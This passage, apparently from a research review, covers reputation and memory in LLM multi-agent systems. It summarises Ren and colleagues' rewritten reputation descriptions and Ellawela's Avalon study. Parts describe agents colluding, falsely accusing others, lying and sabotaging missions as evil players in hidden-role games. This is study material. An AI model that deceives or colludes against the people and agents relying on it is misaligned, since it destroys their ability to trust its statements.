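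Agents coped better with lying outsiders. When two colluding agents always defected, praised each other and falsely accused everyone else, most of the models still earned more than the colluders.

### Reputations that agents rewrite

Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, built a system in which each agent stores a reputation for every agent it has met or heard about, made up of a short description and a score from −1 to 1. After an encounter or a piece of gossip, a language model writes a new description from the old one and the latest event. The agent then acts on the newest version.

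Ren and colleagues report that this system kept cooperation from collapsing in a prisoner's dilemma, a resource-sharing game and an investment game. Agents could also cut ties with partners they distrusted, which protects cooperators even if the descriptions are crude. Removing any one part of the system lowered cooperation, but that test doesn't compare a rewritten description with the full record it replaces.

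The agents also preferred to pass on good news about others, whereas people tend to pass on bad news. This can weaken deterrence, because an agent that cheats a stranger has less to fear if the victim keeps quiet.

#### Fifty games of Avalon

In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, Ellawela (2026) had copies of GPT-5.1 play The Resistance: Avalon, a game in which each player is secretly good or evil. Players choose teams for a series of missions, which evil players try to sabotage without being caught. After each game, the agents learn everyone's role, and each writes two or three sentences about its own play and a brief observation about every other player. In the next game, each agent sees its last three self-assessments and all the observations it has collected about the others.

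In 50 games with the same five agents, the notes described players very differently depending on their role. For the three agents whose results Ellawela breaks down by role, "straightforward" appeared 71 times when they had been good and twice when they had been evil. Agents also used their notes and referred to earlier games 105 times in their discussions.

To measure the effect on trust, Ellawela counted favorable words about each player in the first 20 games. Over the next 30 games, the two players with the most favorable words joined approved teams 150 times, 46% more often than the two with the fewest, who joined 103 times. Excluding the times leaders picked themselves, the difference was still 38%.

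This is a correlation, and the reputations may have had little to do with character. All five agents were copies of one model, so the favorable words may mostly reflect which agents drew good roles early on. Roles were random in each new game, so an agent's past loyalty did not predict its present loyalty. One agent warned the others in game 35 that relying on past games could be a trap. Evil players are also supposed to sabotage missions, so a bad reputation could not deter them as it deters a donor from refusing.

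A separate set of games compared agents that kept notes with agents that had no memory of earlier games. Evil players won 40 of 60 games when agents had notes and 48 of 60 when they did not. The notes may have helped the good team identify evil players, although a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in ten. No group received the full transcripts of earlier games, so the comparison does not show how much agents lose by having notes instead of the whole record.
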